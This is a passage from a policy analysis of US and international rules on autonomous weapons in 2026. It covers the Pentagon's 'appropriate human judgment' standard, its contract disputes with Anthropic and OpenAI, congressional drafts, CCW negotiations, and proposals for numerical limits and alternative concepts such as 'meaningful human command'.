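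Legal disagreement is a weaker explanation for refusing to negotiate at all. States that disagree about what the law requires could use a treaty to settle the question, and the United States itself wants the group to clarify how the existing rules apply. The argument that existing law is enough would also be more convincing if governments showed how they apply it. Russia opposes any universal mechanism for legal reviews of new weapons and stresses that the law does not oblige states to publish the results. Mako finds that China reveals little about its own reviews. Outsiders are asked to trust that national reviews will stop unlawful weapons without being able to check whether any review has done so.

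## Has "appropriate human judgment" restrained the Pentagon in 2026?

No public evidence shows that "appropriate levels of human judgment" stopped an American weapon in 2026. That year the Pentagon pressed AI companies to lift their own limits on military use, revised its targeting doctrine and announced a new command for autonomous warfare, apparently without changing the standard's wording. The phrase mattered more in the Pentagon's arguments with its suppliers and with Congress over who should set the limits.

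### "Any lawful use"

On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that put speed first. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes the memo's claims that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people want, so the second claim is hard to reconcile with Directive 3000.09, which is meant to prevent weapons from doing what their users did not intend. But the directive asks only that such failures stay at "acceptable levels", which leaves some room for the claim.

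Hegseth also demanded that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. AI companies' terms usually forbid some legal uses, and he wanted military contracts without those restrictions.

A supplier that agreed to this could not hold the Pentagon to its own standard on human judgment. The department can rewrite or waive the directive, no statute made the phrase a general rule for weapons, and the United States maintains in Geneva that the law of war does not require human control. If a commander used an AI model to guide the two-hour search for vehicles over 100 square kilometers, the supplier could object only that the search was illegal. The search would still need the senior review or a waiver, but the Pentagon alone would decide on either.

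### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already supplied the Pentagon and accepted most military work, but it refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on February 26, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate the choice and engagement of targets. He accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defense, but considered current AI models too unreliable to power them and offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability.

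This objection is narrower than the campaigners' moral one, because better technology could remove it. It is closer to the directive's clauses on testing. But the directive lets senior officials decide when a weapon is reliable enough, and Anthropic wanted to decide that for its own models.

The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. The second point is partly persuasive. A company does not answer to voters and can't see most of the plans it would be judging, and the boundary of "fully autonomous" is open to dispute, as Tan points out. A Phalanx gun is autonomous under the directive, for example, but seems to fall outside Amodei's description as long as a crew supervises it. The first point is weaker because it excludes very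 little if launching the weapon counts as human involvement.

On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related one.

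The directive "featured prominently" in the dispute, according to Basumallik and colleagues, but it could not settle it, because it allows the weapons Anthropic refused to support if senior officials approve them. If it had prohibited them, the two sides would have had little to fight about. For a few weeks, Anthropic's contract terms therefore limited one use of AI more firmly than the government's standard did, although they covered only Anthropic's models and the Pentagon could buy from another supplier.

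### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted all lawful uses but said the agreement included a limit on autonomous weapons. According to the extract it published, the department will not use OpenAI's models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

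The limit in OpenAI's clause therefore depends on what Department policy requires, and the directive does not require human control of autonomous weapons. In March 2026, shortly after OpenAI signed, American delegates in Geneva were still rejecting the term "human control". A weapon needs operator control to count as semi-autonomous, but one without it goes to the senior review as an autonomous weapon. Read literally, OpenAI's clause excludes almost nothing that the Pentagon would otherwise allow. If "human control" is read more generously, as shorthand for the directive's requirements, the clause only repeats them.

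As another reason for confidence, OpenAI said the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by rewriting its policy. This became important in June, when the president ordered the policy rewritten. However, the published extract gives the directive's 2023 date only in a sentence about testing, and the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date.

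OpenAI also said that it would provide its models only through the cloud and not install them on weapons. This is probably the stronger safeguard, because a munition that has lost its radio link cannot reach a model in a data center, and jamming is one of the main reasons to want a munition that chooses targets itself. But a drone with a working link could still receive its targets from a model in the cloud.

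The table applies the rival rules to the same case, in which an AI model picks the targets during the two-hour search for vehicles. It assumes that the search itself complies with the law of war, which would be hard to show if the commander expected many civilian trucks.

| Rule | May the model pick the targets? | Who could loosen the rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" | Yes | Congress, by changing the law |
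| Anthropic's limit | No | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's clause, read literally | Yes, because policy does not require human control | The Pentagon, unless the contract fixes the 2023 policy |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, after the senior review or a waiver | The Pentagon |

### Human monitoring in the targeting doctrine

In April the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the guidance the services share on how to choose and strike targets. In the new version, it anticipates systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is roughly what people in the public debate call a human on the loop.

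The change is compatible with the directive, which has always permitted operator-supervised weapons. But an offensive weapon that opened fire under human monitoring would still need approval through the senior review, which doctrine cannot grant. "Actions" could also mean something much milder than firing, such as sending a drone back for a second look. A person who monitors may not be able to intervene in time, so "monitoring" alone implies less control than the directive's category of supervised weapons.

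The larger effect may be on software that never fires anything. The directive's governing sentence applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous *weapons*. Tan writes that in the war with Iran, AI was already automating or advising on steps before and after the aiming and firing. The company Scale AI promotes what it calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would plan multi-step actions and propose them to commanders. Tan finds it unclear where such systems fit in the Pentagon's policy. If a program drew up 200 targets overnight and a tired officer approved them all, the governing sentence would cover the missiles fired at them. It might not cover the program that did most of the selecting, though the department's AI principles would apply.

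Some members of Congress have noticed the gap, and the House committee's draft of the annual defense bill would require guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would cover software that develops targets and recommends engagements.

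### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires him to review it every year after that. The stated purposes of the update and reviews, as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, are to "account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems" and to ensure that the military adopts systems "that respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

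These purposes would fit several different rewrites. Respecting the chain of command could mean that an AI system does what commanders want, which the 2023 directive already calls for at length. After the fight with Anthropic, it could also mean that a supplier's terms must not restrict how commanders use a weapon. Neither quoted purpose mentions human judgment or civilians, but neither requires Hegseth to remove the standard.

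Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week later, worried that a rushed update might speed up fielding, compress testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego 2026). He pointed to the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Most of his argument was about American interests. He warned that weapons fielded in haste could kill US or allied troops, and that an enemy could trick one into hitting civilians in a country that hosts American forces, to get that country to close its bases or airspace to them. He asked how the new text would guard against this, whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

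The argument is shrewd because even a government with little interest in new humanitarian rules might accept it as a reason to keep strict tests. But Gallego was writing about risks in a text that nobody outside the department had seen. In his letter, first reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, he asked for answers by June 26.

The 90-day deadline passed on September 3. Press reports in mid-September still cited the 2023 version, and no new text appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without releasing it, though it published both the 2012 and 2023 versions. It must report any change to the defense committees, so some members of Congress should know which happened. As far as the public can tell, the 2023 wording remains in force.

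The department expanded without waiting for new wording. On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which would build drones and other autonomous systems for all the services. He complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a November 30 memo set October 1, 2027, as the date for the command to begin operating. The milestones she lists include careers in robotics, a nominee for commander and talks with Congress about "acquisition and service-like authorities", but not a revised directive.

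The services and agencies must submit their own weapons to the senior review. The rewritten policy would need to give the same duty to a new command that buys weapons much as a service does, or some of the most autonomous weapons in the arsenal might have no clear sponsor in the process. The planners expect to proceed even without Congress. According to Vincent, they wrote that if no legislation comes, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

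### "Always in the loop"

Meanwhile, the department publicly described its policy as much stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official says that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

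The directive has no such requirement, though the official may have meant that a person always decides to activate the weapon. The Congressional Research Service reads the American standard similarly, and most uses of autonomous weapons would meet it on that reading. But "in the loop" normally means that a person selects the targets, and journalists and voters are likely to understand it that way. The statement could also describe what the military does rather than what it must do. Tan has found no reports that the United States has deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, though the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so. Even as a description, the statement is too strong, because a Phalanx in automatic mode fires with its crew on the loop at most.

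If the public believes the rule already exists, Congress has less reason to write one. The department can also stop keeping a human in the loop without changing its policy, much as the British government can.

### What Congress would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 on June 10, five days after the president ordered the rewrite. Congress passes one nearly every year, so it is the most likely route for any law on autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft mostly follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies.

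The Senate draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise" that judgment. The directive requires weapons to *allow* people to exercise it, so under the draft, designing weapons that way would no longer be enough.

The draft then lists what the weapons themselves must have:

- supervision by human operators;
- a way for people to intervene or end the use of force;
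- fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge;
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.

The last item is the most useful for accountability. If a munition hits a civilian truck, investigators could find out what it detected and why it fired, whereas the directive calls more generally for auditable technology. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, write the existing senior review into law, and forbid the use of AI to decide on launching nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that weapons work against an enemy that adapts, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

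A separate provision bars the use of AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The provision prohibits only weapons that fall below a level of human judgment the draft does not specify, so it is narrower than the ban on killer robots described in the headline. Officials could still find that a commander's judgment before launch was enough.

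The draft also requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, a term from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill covers the design and use of both weapons and AI capabilities. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes it as codifying the 2023 policy, and quotes Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, who saw it as a response to fears that an autonomous weapon might kill civilians with no clear human decision-maker in the chain. The draft's items about intervention and monitoring do more to prevent that outcome. Responsibility alone wouldn't prevent it, since a commander can be responsible for a strike that nobody could foresee.

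How much more the committee's text would require depends on its qualifiers. A standalone Senate bill with similar requirements, published on GovInfo, applies them only "to the maximum extent practicable", and requires supervision and a means to intervene only "when appropriate given system design". The Arms Control Association's summary of the committee's text mentions no such qualifiers. A Harpy that its crew cannot call back would fail an unqualified requirement. If the qualifiers were included, its makers could argue that supervision isn't appropriate because the Harpy is designed to work out of contact, and the requirement would exempt the weapons that most need supervision.

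The House committee took a lighter approach. According to Basumallik and colleagues, its draft would require the Pentagon to update its policy within a year of enactment and to "preserve existing human command responsibility". The department would have to identify the people who authorize, supervise and end each use of force.

| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | House committee draft | Senate committee draft |
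|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Design must allow appropriate judgment | Policy must preserve human command responsibility | Personnel must exercise appropriate judgment |
| Stopping a weapon | The weapon must keep to its limits, and AI weapons need a way to disengage | Procedures must identify who ends the use of force | The system must include a way for people to intervene |
| Who writes the details | The Pentagon | The Pentagon, within a year | Congress, in much greater detail |

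Neither the directive nor the descriptions of the two drafts include a limit on area or duration. The two-hour search could satisfy the Senate's list if it had a working radio link and a supervisor.

The Senate draft does not mention the directive's waiver for urgent military need. Congress accepted the waiver in the act for fiscal year 2026, which requires only notice of each use within 30 days. The notice must describe the weapon, the reasons and the expected duration, and must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear whether the waiver would survive the Senate's new standards. They suggest codifying all or part of the directive while keeping some power to deviate from it, and having the provisions expire after one or two years so that Congress would have to reconsider outdated rules.

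Writing the phrase into law would also change what the contracts with AI companies allow. "Any lawful use" would no longer include lethal force without appropriate human judgment, because such force would break a statute. A supplier would then have a legal ground for objecting that the Pentagon could not remove by revising its own policy. OpenAI's clause would also cover more requirements, since it refers to law as well as policy and the Senate's fail-safe rule mentions manual control.

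None of this was law by early December. On July 14 the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a final text. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) names total defense spending as the most difficult issue, followed by possible renewed military action against Iran, so the rules on autonomous weapons were apparently not the main obstacle. In early December Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about whether the bill would back the new command.

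Reed may get another chance if his language is dropped. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on January 3, 2027, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) says Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee. He would still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

### Stopped, slowed or permitted

Senior reviewers could have rejected a weapon in 2026 without the public hearing of it. No offensive use of a fully autonomous weapon has been reported, which is consistent with a policy that works. But it could also be that the technology isn't ready, as Amodei argued, or that commanders don't trust it. Tan mentions that Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually become fully autonomous. Whether the reviewers approve it, and on what terms, would be much better evidence of the standard's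 effect than anything that happened in 2026.

The evidence that the rules slow things down is somewhat better. The administration probably wouldn't have ordered an update of the directive in a memorandum about removing barriers if it thought the directive made no difference. But most of the delay presumably comes from the two rounds of approval and the testing, which would take about as long if the directive used a different phrase.

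It is easier to see what the phrase permitted. The January memo, the April doctrine and the September command all fit within it, so Hegseth did not have to ask for an exception or explain a change of policy. The phrase also let the Pentagon answer Anthropic by pointing to safeguards that did not exclude the disputed use, and it left OpenAI's clause with little to enforce. If the policy had required a person to select every target outside air and missile defense, the Pentagon would have had to explain the doctrine's "human monitoring", and OpenAI's clause would have been a real limit.

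The vagueness probably helped in Congress, however. Republicans on the Senate committee could accept "appropriate levels of human judgment" because it was already Pentagon policy. As part of that standard, they also accepted requirements for supervision, intervention and records that the Pentagon had never imposed on all its autonomous weapons.

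## Would more precise wording work better?

The Senate committee kept the Pentagon's phrase and added specific requirements under it. Treaty negotiators also have to decide how much to spell out. Precise rules can specify which targets a weapon may attack, how far it may search and for how long. It is much harder to write a precise rule for how well a person must understand an attack, and both phrases were meant to protect that understanding. A general phrase can cover it, but only if someone is responsible for deciding what the phrase means in particular cases.

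### The case for an open phrase

Rebecca Crootof, a law scholar then at Yale, accepted in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that nobody agreed on what the phrase required. One state might demand a human in the loop, another a human on the loop, and a third might consider programming the weapon enough. Crootof thought this vagueness could be a strength. International law depends on consent, and states often find it easier to accept a broad principle first and work out the details later. For example, they agreed that everyone has a right to life while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment.

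The law of war already contains many imprecise terms. It forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or that cause unnecessary suffering, and it requires attackers to take "feasible" precautions. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances. That definition barely narrows the term, but armies still manage to train people to apply it.

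Open terms also suit technology that changes quickly. Crootof gives the example of cyber defense, where software may have to respond before anyone could approve the response. A rule written with drones in mind might be dangerous there, whereas a general standard could require different things for drones and for cyber defense.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, recommended "meaningful human control" in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) as a way to discuss autonomous weapons, but "not a solution" to the legal and technical questions. Diplomats could use the phrase without technical training or predicting what engineers would build next. The institute thought a precise definition might be unnecessary, since treaties do not define "unnecessary suffering" either. But it noticed that people had started to drop the end of Article 36's formula, "over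 individual attacks". Some then took the phrase to mean control over a weapon, and others control over its critical functions. This ambiguity is worse than the vagueness of "meaningful", because two governments can agree on how much control they want without noticing that they want it over different things.

Definitions of "meaningful human control" do not remove the vagueness either. Crootof pointed out that if states adopted Horowitz and Scharre's definition, they would stop arguing about "meaningful" and start arguing about "informed decisions", "sufficient information" and "proper training". She seems right, because any description of a good decision will contain at least one word that people have to interpret.

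Crootof's support was conditional on the existing duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution serving as a "floor" for interpreting the phrase. Suppose a commander can attack a target with a precision-guided munition or a piloted bomber. A strict rule about control might favor the bomber because a person is closer to the target, although the munition would often put fewer civilians and soldiers at risk. Crootof would reject any reading of "control" that led to the more dangerous choice.

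This floor protects civilians if the phrase is read as demanding too much control, but not if it is read as demanding too little. A state could count programming as control, obey the rest of the law of war and stay above the floor, so the phrase would add nothing to existing law. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* raises a similar problem with the usual definitions, because the law already requires combatants to gather information about the target and the weapon's effects.

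Crootof also doubted that any wording could close the gap in criminal responsibility, though Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic hoped a duty of control would. An operator might make an informed decision to launch a well-tested weapon, which then does something that would be a war crime if a person had done it on purpose. The operator would not be guilty of a war crime, and neither would anyone else, because nobody acted willfully. She proposed instead that states be liable for "war torts" and compensate the victims.

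### Who would give the phrase its meaning?

Crootof expected states to give the phrase meaning by applying it, especially in their legal reviews of new weapons. Other open-ended terms acquired meaning this way, but in public, through military manuals and court judgments. In the 2003 *Galić* case, about the siege of Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had to decide when civilian harm is excessive. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive casualties. The test is still open-ended, but lawyers can argue from it and compare later cases with it.

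Nothing comparable exists for "control and human judgment." The CCW has no court. The main military powers keep most of their weapon reviews secret, and secret reviews do not narrow the phrase's meaning. One state could approve the two-hour search for vehicles over 100 square kilometers and another could reject it, without either learning that they had read the phrase differently.

One of Crootof's own examples shows the danger of open rules. Campaigners argued that the old rule against indiscriminate weapons already prohibited anti-personnel mines. The United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were lawful. Crootof presented this as the sort of good-faith disagreement that open rules allow, but the rule never settled it, and the campaigners got their ban only through a separate treaty in 1997.

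Roff and Moyes wrote in 2016 that supporters of meaningful human control had left its details open "so as to foster conversation and agreement", and that it was time to fill them in. Ten years later, states have discussed the issue and reached some agreement, but many of the details are still missing.

Governments could clarify open wording without a court. They could publish summaries of their reviews that leave out technical secrets, or appoint a panel of experts to give opinions on hypothetical cases. The panel could judge without classified data whether a commander who launches a two-hour search over farmland exercises enough control. But a government that dislikes precise rules will probably dislike this scrutiny too, as Russia does. Governments can therefore agree on open wording more easily than on the institutions that would make it useful.

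### What made the ban on blinding lasers precise

The CCW's parties have written at least one very precise ban. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits lasers "specifically designed, as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions" to blind people permanently.

The awkward wording in the middle of that clause settled a disagreement over the word "specifically". Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, described the negotiations from the ICRC's side. American delegates said that "specifically designed" covered a laser even if blinding was only one of its functions. The French delegates understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". Under the French reading, a manufacturer might have escaped the ban by giving the weapon a second use. The ICRC's delegate urged the others to write the American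 meaning into the text, and they did. Otherwise, the three delegations would have agreed to a ban that each understood differently.

The protocol on blinding laser weapons also defines blindness with a number. A person counts as blind if they cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200. The United States had proposed 400 feet. John Marshall, a specialist in laser injuries, told delegates that this was the wrong scale because it measures how blurred a person's sight is, which suits diseases such as cataracts, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. He recommended describing the injury as a disabling, irreparable loss of sight. Some delegations insisted on a figure so that they could tell whether somebody had broken the rule, and one added that its weapons designers needed it. The protocol therefore contains both a description and a figure, although the figure is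 not very relevant to laser injuries.

Several features of the weapon made such precision possible. Blinding is a single, recognizable injury. Armies wanted to keep lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, but these had a different purpose, so drafters could mostly separate them from the ones they wanted to ban. Armies also did not yet depend on blinding lasers, though a Chinese company was marketing a portable one and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted one. Doswald-Beck called the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had yet used in battle.

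Autonomous weapons have few of these advantages. They can cause any injury that ordinary weapons cause, and many armies already depend on them for air defense. A munition that is acceptable over an empty desert may be unacceptable over a town, so knowing the designer's purpose is little help in judging whether a particular use is safe.

Agreement on blinding lasers also came before the precise wording. In January 1995 the United States was the only state to oppose having a protocol at all. Its delegate argued that the problems for legitimate lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits", quoted in Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Human Rights Watch then published a report on American laser programs, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary. On September 1, three weeks before the conference, the Pentagon announced that it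 prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to blind and would support negotiations. The protocol's central article borrowed heavily from that announcement. The drafters were recording a decision that the main opponent had already made, and the governments that refuse a treaty on autonomous weapons have not yet made a similar one.

Even this protocol is only partly precise. Many delegates wanted a general rule against using any laser to blind people, but the British and Americans feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a range-finder would face war crimes charges. The compromise requires states to take "all feasible precautions", an open standard, to avoid blinding people with other lasers. Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four objected, partly because a ban would need inspections, and the protocol prohibits only use and transfer. An Austrian proposal would have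 required the parties to consult each other about problems of interpretation, but it was dropped for lack of time.

The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is the closest equivalent to the laser ban. It also singles out one use, and a reviewer could usually check whether a target profile describes a person. Some cases would still be difficult. Doswald-Beck worried about the laser protocol's exception for lasers used against optical equipment, since a laser aimed at binoculars leaves them undamaged and blinds the person holding them. Similarly, operators could call a weapon programmed to attack motorcycles an anti-vehicle weapon, even though it would kill the rider nearly every time.

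### Replacing the adjective with numbers

A treaty could avoid the argument over "meaningful" and "appropriate" by limiting what the weapon does. The ICRC's recommendations take this approach but contain no figures. UNIDIR, however, pointed to two precedents for numerical limits. One is the 1907 Hague convention's one-hour limit on drifting mines. The other is the CCW's 1996 rules, which require at least nine in ten anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allow no more than one in a thousand to work after 120 days.

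| Limit | What it would catch | What it would miss | How a state could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only targets that are military by nature | A search for "any truck" | Civilians standing next to a real tank | Write a profile for a military truck that also matches civilian models |
| Maximum area | A hunt across 100 square kilometers | A search of one crowded street | Send several munitions to neighboring areas |
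| Maximum duration | A munition that circles all day | A bus that arrives in the first minute | Switch the weapon on again when its time runs out |
| Maximum number of attacks per order | A drone that fires several missiles on one order | A single strike on the wrong target | Count a scattered group of vehicles as one target |

UNIDIR raised some of these problems in 2014. Armies often use weapons in places and for purposes that the designers did not intend, so a limit written for one setting may not last. UNIDIR also asked whether operators would simply reactivate a weapon at the end of each permitted period, and how anyone could verify that a weapon out of radio contact had stopped.

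The vehicle-hunting munition example shows how much reactivation and splitting matter. Suppose a treaty allowed each munition to search at most 10 square kilometers for half an hour. At the invented traffic and error rates used earlier, that would mean about one mistaken match in every 40 launches. A commander who wanted to search 100 square kilometers for two hours could send ten munitions at once and replace them every half hour. All 40 launches would be legal, and together they would produce an average of about one mistaken match, the same number as one munition searching the whole area for two hours. They could also do more damage, because a lone munition destroys itself on its first strike, while the 40 could hit several trucks.

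The limit would still have some value, because the commander would have to make four decisions instead of one, and no decision would be more than half an hour old. A truck traveling at 30 kilometers an hour could come from up to 15 kilometers away during each search, rather than 60. If the first ten munitions found a column of refugees, the commander could stop. But these benefits would disappear if software relaunched the munitions automatically, so the treaty would also have to require a person to order each relaunch after looking at new information, and define what counts as looking at it.

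Fixed limits also don't adjust to the setting. In a town with ten times the traffic, a search within the limits would make 0.25 mistaken matches on average, or one for every four launches. The treaty would permit that search but forbid a two-hour search in a desert with a hundredth of the original traffic, even though the search in the town would make 25 times as many mistaken matches. Drafters could add a separate limit for places where civilians live, as the ICRC wants, or cap the number of civilian vehicles that a commander expects to enter the area. But somebody would have to estimate that number before launch, and the law would need a standard for how careful the estimate must be.

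Measurable limits have an important advantage over either phrase because outsiders can check some of them. For example, an inspector can test a battery to confirm that it lasts only 20 minutes and so cannot power a two-hour search. Limits written in software are easier to change after an inspection, but stored records could show how long a weapon had searched. The Senate committee's draft would require some records of this kind.

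A sensible treaty would probably combine specific rules with a general duty, as the laser protocol did. It could prohibit weapons that target people, set numerical limits on each search, and require a human order before another search begins. A general duty of human control would still cover uses that stay within every numerical limit but are reckless, such as a ten-minute search of a market street.

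### Is "control" the right word?

Some critics think negotiators have been trying to define the wrong thing. Ekelhof (2019) complained in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that nobody knew what "meaningful human control" meant in practice. A year earlier, on the ICRC's law and policy blog, she had tested the phrase against an ordinary bombing mission, drawing on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners.

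In Ekelhof's example, an F-16 pilot flies at night through cloud and heavy rain to bomb a military compound with GPS-guided bombs. Before takeoff the pilot receives a file describing the compound, with its coordinates, the points to hit, the recommended weapons, a weather forecast and an estimate of the harm to civilians. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target, and the pilot does not gather intelligence or analyze the law. The pilot flies to within range but cannot see the compound. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs, the pilot presses the switch, and satellites guide the bombs to the coordinates.

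The pilot's actions alone look much like those of the man who presses a button whenever a light comes on, but the mission may still be careful and lawful because other people did the thinking. Ekelhof concluded that control is "distributed" among many people at different stages, and that diplomats should ask how a whole military organization keeps control of its critical decisions. She feared that a treaty based on a false picture of how armies work could weaken existing law. She did not want to abandon the phrase completely, because it could still mark the limit of acceptable behavior.

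Her account of ordinary bombing is convincing, and it is a good reason not to judge a weapon only by what its operator sees. It gives less support to weapons that search for their targets, because control can be spread over many people only if at least one of them chooses the particular target. In the F-16 mission, somebody has examined the compound that the bomb will hit. When a munition searches for vehicles, its commander, lawyers and programmers may all do their jobs well without any of them having examined the truck it finds.

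Sharing control among many people can also make it hard to hold anyone accountable. The German research institute GIGA warns that spreading responsibility among commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers creates an "accountability void", because no one person understands the system well enough to be held responsible. Armies could reduce this risk by recording who approved what, as they already do for planned targets.

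#### Embedded judgment

Lena Trabucco, a researcher on military technology and law, extends the idea of distributed control to the whole life of a weapon. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* summarizes her argument that developers, commanders and operators exercise control through a series of judgments. Developers choose the training data and design the operators' screen. Commanders decide whether to deploy the weapon and set its area, targets and time. Operators guide and watch the weapon and stop it if necessary, but Trabucco considers their influence limited because they tire, trust machines too readily and may not keep up with them. She wants states to specify "where, when, and by whom" people exercise judgment.

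That requirement is more useful than another adjective because a reviewer could ask for names and dates. But if governments count judgments, a long list of early decisions could make an unsupervised weapon look well controlled. Israel's argument about design and testing has this weakness. Trabucco warns against assuming that human control exists when it may not. Her proposal would be safer with a rule that good decisions at one stage cannot make up for a missing decision at another, since an engineer who chose excellent training data cannot know the conditions in which someone launches the weapon five years later.

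#### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing "control" with "command". They argue that "control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them, and so deprives armies of some of the technology's advantages. Australian military doctrine, which they quote, treats command as a matter of responsibility, authority, decisions, leadership and accountability, and control as a narrower authority over how others carry out their orders.

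Their model is "mission command", which many Western armies say they practice. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to choose the method. An officer told to keep a bridge open, for example, does not need permission to move a gun. On this view, people would direct capable machines in roughly the same way.

The critics of control are right about micromanagement only for the strictest versions of the phrase. The 2016 framework by Roff and Moyes allowed a weapon to act alone within an attack, and the Delft philosophers' tracking condition requires a system to respond to its commander's reasons. The comparison with subordinates is also weak where it matters most. Mission command depends on mutual trust and shared understanding, and Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of its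 principles. A lieutenant who realizes that the bridge is full of refugees can refuse to fire, and a court can punish one who fires anyway. A munition can't refuse in this way or be punished, so its commander needs to set firmer limits on it than on a trusted officer.

Changing the noun could also move attention away from civilians. A weapon might carry out a commander's intent perfectly even if that intent was careless. Using the word "command" would make clear who is responsible for that, as the UN's Guiding Principles already do, but not what the commander had to know before using the weapon.

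#### Better results without control

Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, doubts that the law should require human control at all. She argues that weapons that learn might eventually process more information than people can and harm fewer civilians, in which case requiring a person to approve each attack could make things worse. She endorses Alan Schuller's test, under which it must be "reasonably predictable" that the weapon will comply with the law of war. She would add a duty to program the weapon for the best achievable compliance, not just a reasonable level.

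A test based on results is attractive because civilians care more about surviving than about who made the decision. But "reasonably predictable" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate", so the same courts, panels or published reviews would have to define it. Hua also describes learning weapons as hard to predict and explain, which would make the test difficult for them to pass at present. The test would also leave the ICRC's ethical objection unanswered.

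#### When AI agents choose the evidence

The most troubling criticism concerns software that never fires a weapon. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) examines agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These agents plan their own steps toward a goal, use other tools and store earlier results. Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, expects armies to use them to combine reports from drones, radars and intercepted messages into one picture of the battlefield, though she acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have gone.

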